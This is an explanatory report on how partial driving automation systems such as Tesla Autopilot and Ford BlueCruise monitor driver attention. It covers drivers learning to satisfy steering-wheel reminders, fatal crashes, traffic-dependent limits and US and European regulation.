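A warning timer that resets whenever the driver looks at the road can miss a distracted driver. With a three-second limit, a driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for 2.9 seconds and then at the road for one second never gets a warning, yet watches the road only about a quarter of the time. A timer that adds up the time spent looking away over the past half-minute would catch this driver.

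Cameras can also fail for simple reasons. In a September 2026 letter, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transport secretary whether regulators had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He cited an NBC News report on 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas.

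When the driver doesn't respond to a warning, the car escalates. On a 2020 Tesla Model 3, the first reminder was a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a written message, followed by louder and more prominent alerts. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

### Whether hands on the wheel help

In the test-track experiment that Pipkorn and colleagues analysed, drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel got a message if they let go for five seconds and a message with a sound after ten seconds. The rule did keep most drivers' hands on the wheel, with 28 of these 30 drivers holding it as they approached the obstacle.

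The rule did not make drivers react sooner. In the comparison between two groups of 30 with the same training, the typical driver began to steer 1.31 seconds before reaching the obstacle with the rule and 1.58 seconds before without it, a difference that was not significant. Crash rates were also similar, at 30% with the rule and 26% without it. With groups this small, the data are compatible with anything from a 17-percentage-point reduction in the crash rate to a 25-point increase. The experiment rules out a dramatic benefit in this situation but could have missed a moderate one.

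About half of the drivers who crashed never began to steer. They had trouble deciding to act, and having a hand on the wheel shortens only the time it takes to steer after that decision.

A hands-on rule may help more when a car drifts out of its lane than when there is a bag in the road, because a driver holding the wheel can feel the drift and resist it but can't feel the bag ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers had to hold the wheel only after they had ignored reminders to look up. Those drivers were better at correcting a car that drifted out of its lane without warning.

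*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) also found a benefit. In a desktop simulator, people supervising a Level 2 system while doing a memory task on a laptop were more likely to respond to an obstacle if they had to keep a hand on the wheel. The two groups had 13 people each and the drives lasted under three minutes, so this is weak evidence. The finding is compatible with the test-track result if holding the wheel helps people whose attention is elsewhere but does little for people who are looking at the hazard and waiting for the car to respond.

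*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) suggests that what the system requires of drivers should depend on their behaviour. An inattentive driver would first have to rest both hands on the wheel, then hold it against the system's steering, and finally steer. Nobody has yet shown that this would have prevented the collisions with the bag.

### How drivers learn to satisfy the reminders

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by measuring torque on the steering wheel. The drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of the warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning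 it enough for the sensor to detect.

Seventy-two warnings, about 2%, went beyond the first reminder. Sixteen of these went through the whole sequence and locked the driver out, and 12 of those lockouts involved the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%, so a given reminder was about 71% less likely to escalate. Drivers had learned how long they could wait and what would stop the alert. In the seconds around the reminders, they also looked away from the road more, did more secondary tasks and took both hands off the wheel more often.

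Drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel because the system accepted that as a response to its reminders. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed to ensure that drivers become more attentive.

It is unclear whether the drivers were less safe by the end of the month. Their lapses became shorter, and long lapses are the most dangerous. But the lapses also became more frequent, and a driver who looks up only to cancel an alert may notice little of the road. The study had no comparison group without reminders, and attention might have declined more in such a group. It also did not test camera-based monitoring, which is harder to get around by nudging the steering wheel.

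Gaze tracking could identify some risky drivers before an emergency. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an analysis by Tivesten and others of the test-track drivers' behaviour in the half-hour before the obstacle appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road ahead too little, stared fixedly at the centre of it, or responded slowly to attention reminders. Looking too little was the most common of these habits, present in 70% of those who crashed. A camera that checks only whether a driver's eyes are on the road would rate a driver with a fixed stare as highly attentive.

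### Two crashes with camera monitoring

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US crashes but can't issue regulations, studied two fatal 2024 crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. In each crash, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. The crashes killed three people, and neither driver tried to brake, according to Shepardson of Reuters.

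The San Antonio driver was looking at the navigation system and received two alerts to watch the road in the 30 seconds before the crash, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than 900 metres in that time. The car detected inattention at least sometimes, but the alerts did little good because the driver could ignore them.

The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone. Investigators attributed the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of the system. They concluded that Ford's driver monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement" (quoted in Collision Repair Mag).

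A drunk driver might have crashed in any car. Two crashes also cannot show how often camera monitoring fails, and nobody counts the times an alert made a driver look up in time. But both crashes happened on the kind of road where these systems work best and drivers feel safest.

### Should the rule depend on the traffic?

A carmaker can set a fixed limit on how long drivers may look away, relax the limit in light traffic, or tighten it in light traffic because drivers are least attentive then, and there are serious arguments for each option.

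A fixed limit is the easiest for drivers to understand and for regulators to test, and it does not depend on the car's estimate of the danger. It also fits the earlier model of monitoring, in which the time available to react determines how often to look. But it ignores speed. A three-second glance covers 25 metres at 30 km/h and 108 metres at 130 km/h, so one limit will be needlessly strict in a traffic jam or too loose on a motorway.

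One argument for relaxing the limit is that needless warnings teach drivers to ignore warnings. Cabrall and colleagues found some support for this in a car that took over from distracted drivers. People disliked the car when it reacted to the driver's eyes alone. When it also required a hazard ahead, such as an obstacle or the edge of the road, it took over less often with no loss of safety, and satisfaction rose to the level of ordinary automated driving.

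Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that many people text while driving anyway, so it is better if they do it with Tesla's software on, according to Sherman's *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?* That holds only if letting drivers text doesn't lead them to text more. Tesla says that cars using its software have seven times fewer major collisions, but it does not share the data for outside review.

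A tighter limit on quiet roads would remind drivers where they most need it. Drivers in the rain already tend to look up unprompted, so reminders make less difference there. But drivers would get the most warnings where warnings seem most pointless, and they might turn the system off or learn to satisfy it as the 14 Tesla drivers did.

The choice between relaxing and tightening depends partly on arithmetic. All the figures below are invented, and the harm figures come from the earlier comparison of rain and dry roads.

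| In 100 hours of driving | Heavy rain | Dry and quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Hours driven | 5 | 60 |
| Share of time the driver looks away without reminders | 10% | 40% |
| Hours spent looking away | 0.5 | 24 |
| Harm per hour of looking away | €2,500 | €250 |
| Total harm | €1,250 | €6,000 |

Each minute of restored attention prevents ten times as much harm in the rain as on the quiet road, but almost five times as much harm occurs on the quiet road overall. If drivers will tolerate only a few reminders, the car should save them for the rain. If they keep heeding reminders however many they get, reminders matter more on the quiet road. The Tesla study suggests that drivers keep responding for at least a month when reminded once every three miles, but also that they may respond without paying attention.

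Relaxing the limit has the same weakness as films that pause themselves, because the car can respond only to dangers it detects. If it misses a stopped lorry, it will relax its check on the driver just when the driver's attention matters most. Speed is a safer guide because the car can measure it without detecting anything outside. For Level 2, this is a reason to prefer a fixed upper limit on every road, with a shorter one when speed is high or visibility is poor. Light traffic alone would not be a reason to extend the limit. No study seems to have compared these rules by testing them on real drivers over weeks, which would be needed to settle the question.

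#### Texting in a Tesla

Tesla seems to have relaxed the limit in late 2025. In November, Musk told shareholders that the company would soon allow people to text while using Full Self-Driving. On 4 December, an X user who had been on the phone for an extended period asked whether the latest version allowed this. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, reports that texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state, and that Tesla's own manual told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot.

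Teslarati's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive* (2025) describes an informal drive soon afterwards that matched Musk's reply. The car allowed phone use in light traffic and prompted the driver to pay attention in heavy congestion. A single drive by a site that covers Tesla closely is weak evidence, and neither the drive nor the reply shows what rule the software follows. Together they make it likely that the checks varied with traffic.

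Mueller of IIHS told Rogelberg that allowing drivers to multitask would invalidate existing safety assessments of these systems, because those assessments are based on a driver who is still taking part. The objection is strong, because evidence that a system is safe under supervision doesn't apply when nobody is supervising it.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), did not ban the practice. Seven months later, it quoted Musk's reply in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), as one of 15 public statements about the system. The agency asked whether each statement was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system has. It also told Tesla to list every activity that is acceptable for drivers to do while using the software. The answer matters because a Level 2 system with a list of permitted distractions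 is hard to distinguish from a Level 3 system without takeover requests.

Drivers can also misjudge when a moment is safe. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's software for years and felt "zero worries" at 20 mph with the system on, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. He crashed into oncoming traffic after bending down to pick up a phone, mistakenly believing the system was on. A gaze check that runs only while the system is on would not have helped.

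In the same article, Guy Mangiamele, who directs the car-testing firm AMCI Testing, estimates that such a system will get something wrong within 500 or 1,000 miles. At 60 mph, 1,000 miles takes about 17 hours. If only one such error in 100 were dangerous, the driver would be needed about once in 1,700 hours. Under the invented figures used earlier, looking away on a dry motorway is worthwhile only if the driver is needed less than once in 10,000 hours, so texting would not be worth the risk.

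### Limits on where the system works

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it is meant to operate. A carmaker can enforce these limits in software, so that the system won't switch on outside mapped motorways or above a certain speed. Drive Pilot originally had such a limit, at 60 km/h. Tesla, by contrast, has advertised its software as working anywhere it is available, "not just on one highway at noon in July in perfect conditions", in one of the posts that NHTSA quoted.

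Operating limits help by excluding the places where the system fails most, such as junctions and streets with pedestrians. At Level 2, they also confine the system to the roads where drivers pay least attention. Suppose that restricting a system to motorways reduces how often the driver needs to intervene from once in 10 hours to once in 200, but raises the share of those interventions that the driver misses from 10% to 50%. Missed interventions then fall from one in 100 hours to one in 400. If a miss on the motorway does more than four times as much damage as the average miss before the restriction, the expected damage per hour of use rises. The restriction may still be worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the need to monitor the driver.

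Speed limits avoid this side effect, because they reduce crash severity and give the driver more time. The Philadelphia car was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. With a 45 mph limit, a car at that speed needs about 2.6 times the braking distance of one at the limit. The NTSB listed Ford's poor integration of speed management with BlueCruise, which allowed such speeds, as a contributing cause. Drivers could set the cruise speed up to 20 mph above the posted limit.

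At Level 3 the car must enforce its own limits, since the driver may not be watching the road. Pipkorn describes draft UN rules for a low-speed Level 3 system, under which the car must ask the driver to take over before it reaches a limit. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to minimise risk at least ten seconds after the request.

Pipkorn's second test-track experiment shows that such a handover can go well. Seventeen drivers encountered a zone of road cones after driving manually and after short and long spells of automation. When automation was on, the car prompted them to take over five or six seconds before the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed the cones. All the drivers got through without hitting a cone, about as well as after manual driving. However, they had met the same cones before and were prompted in time, whereas the drivers who hit the garbage bag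 had neither advantage.

### Shifting control as risk rises

A car could adjust its share of the work continuously instead of switching off at a boundary. Designers call it traded control when the driver and the car do the same task at different times, as when a driver brakes and takes over from cruise control. In shared control, they do it at the same time, as with the weak lane centring in the Corolla study.

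Shared control keeps the driver's hands busy, and a driver who constantly feels the system's shortcomings is less likely to overtrust it. Pipkorn and colleagues think that drivers would steer more and trust less if a system kept its lane less precisely. But the driver would get less relief, and a carmaker would have trouble selling a deliberately worse system.

Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose a framework for adapting automation to risk. DEV stands for driver, environment and vehicle. The framework scores each from 0 to 1: how much of the driver's capacity is available for driving, how much the road demands, and how much of the driving the car could do there. For a road of fixed difficulty, they combine the shortfalls of the driver and the car:

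cumulative deficit = driver deficit + vehicle deficit − 1

Each deficit is 1 minus the score. A negative total means the driver and the car have capacity to spare, while a positive total means together they can't do the whole job and the car should prepare to stop safely.

In an invented example, a driver on a clear motorway scores 0.7 and the car 0.6, so the total is 0.3 + 0.4 − 1, or −0.3. Heavy rain then disables some features and the car's score falls to 0.2. The total rises to 0.1, and the car has to get the driver more involved or stop. If the driver's score rises to 0.9, the total is −0.1 and the trip can continue.

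The two scores are not independent, as Halin and colleagues acknowledge. If the driver in the example leaves more and more to the car on the clear motorway and the driver's score drops to 0.3, the total there is also 0.1, although neither the road nor the car has changed. A car that took on more work whenever its driver's score fell could lower that score further.

Halin and colleagues suggest that less driver involvement may add little risk in simple environments, and that more may be needed as complexity rises. But a quiet motorway is a simple environment, and a missed hazard there can be deadly. The framework's vehicle score counts which features are available, so a feature that is on but silently failing still counts in full. They present the framework as a concept and say that how to measure its scores is still an open question.

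Some carmakers may be moving towards automation that steps in when the driver becomes less able to drive. In 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla about a feature that seemed to offer Full Self-Driving to drivers presumed to be drowsy. Topka objected that the feature recommended a system that needs constant attention to drivers who might be unable to supervise it. A drowsy driver may well be safer for the next few minutes with lane centring on, but the offer also gives them a reason to keep driving.

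Cabrall and colleagues tested a system that avoids part of this problem. The person drives, and the car takes control only when the driver looks away or, in one version, only when the driver looks away and a hazard is near. In the experiment, with 91 participants in seven groups, people supervising ordinary automation were more distracted and more often failed to respond to obstacles than people driving with or without the backup. Hiding the backup from drivers had no appreciable ill effect in the simulator.

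Drivers can't rely on a backup system they don't know about. Over months, however, they would notice that the car never leaves its lane when they look down, and might start to rely on that. The study's drives lasted under three minutes, too short to show how soon this might happen. A software fault also made the car wait three seconds, instead of the intended 1.5, before classing a driver as distracted, so the planned design remains untested.

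### Rules, ratings and investigations

Europe regulates these systems before sale. At the time of the test-track experiment, its rules required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and an audible one after 30. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, known in the regulation as driver control assistance systems. It requires manufacturers to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate warnings when the driver is not. According to Sherman, regulators outside the US have approved hands-free systems from Mercedes and several Chinese carmakers for certain driving conditions.

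The United States has no clear rule on how far carmakers must go to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA acts mainly through recalls and investigations after problems appear. In 2023, it wrote to Tesla about an Autopilot setting that let people drive for long periods without a prompt to touch the wheel. The agency warned that this "relaxation of controls" could lead to greater inattention, InsideEVs reported. That December, Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve its attention checks. The recall software added checks where driving is harder, such as when drivers used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. In late 2025, NHTSA was still investigating whether the changes were adequate.

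Two further NHTSA investigations concern Full Self-Driving. One, described in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), covers 2.9 million cars and concerns manoeuvres that may have broken traffic laws. The other, which NHTSA escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether the system detects fog, glare and airborne dust and warns the driver in time. The agency is examining nine crashes in which drivers may not have known that visibility had become too poor for the cameras. It also asked why Tesla had changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Drivers who feel safe in thin fog will not sense the danger themselves, so they depend on the warning.

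After the two Mach-E crashes, the NTSB called in 2026 for federal performance standards for partial automation, better detection of distraction, and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding and improve drivers' attention. The recommendations are not binding on the government or Ford. Ford said it would take them seriously. NHTSA said it had three BlueCruise investigations pending and would review the proposals.

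Rating bodies have no legal power over carmakers, but they put pressure on them. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars for European buyers, introduced a grading for assisted driving in 2020 that scores how much the car helps and how well it keeps the driver engaged. The lower score counts, so more assistance cannot make up for poor driver engagement. In its first ratings of safeguards, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 partial automation systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Its criteria include whether a system monitors both the driver's gaze and hands, and whether it cannot be used with automatic emergency braking switched off. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers disable that braking.

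| Measure | Does it vary with the driving situation? |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | The duty to keep the driver engaged applies wherever the system runs |
| Euro NCAP and IIHS ratings | No, each system gets one result |
| Tesla's 2023 recall | Yes, with extra checks off controlled-access highways and near traffic controls |
| NHTSA's visibility investigation | Yes, it concerns warnings in fog, glare and dust |
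| NTSB recommendations on BlueCruise | For speed, which depends on the posted limit |

Carmakers also face pressure from courts. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash, finding in part that the company had not done enough to track drivers' attention or to prevent the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla appealed and blamed a reckless driver. Its argument has some force because the law holds the driver responsible at Level 2, but carmakers can also design against foreseeable misuse.

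Transport specialists seem to share the regulators' concern. In a poll of more than 1,000 of them in ten countries, 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the main cause of road-safety problems (Reuters, *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds*, 2026). Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. One Ford commercial showed a mother in the driver's seat pretending to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed (Fortune, 2026). The brake maker Brembo paid for the poll, and opinions are weaker evidence of causes than crash data.

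Tesla wants approval to offer supervised self-driving across Europe. In July 2026, a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against approval unless Tesla disables the software's ability to exceed legal speed limits.
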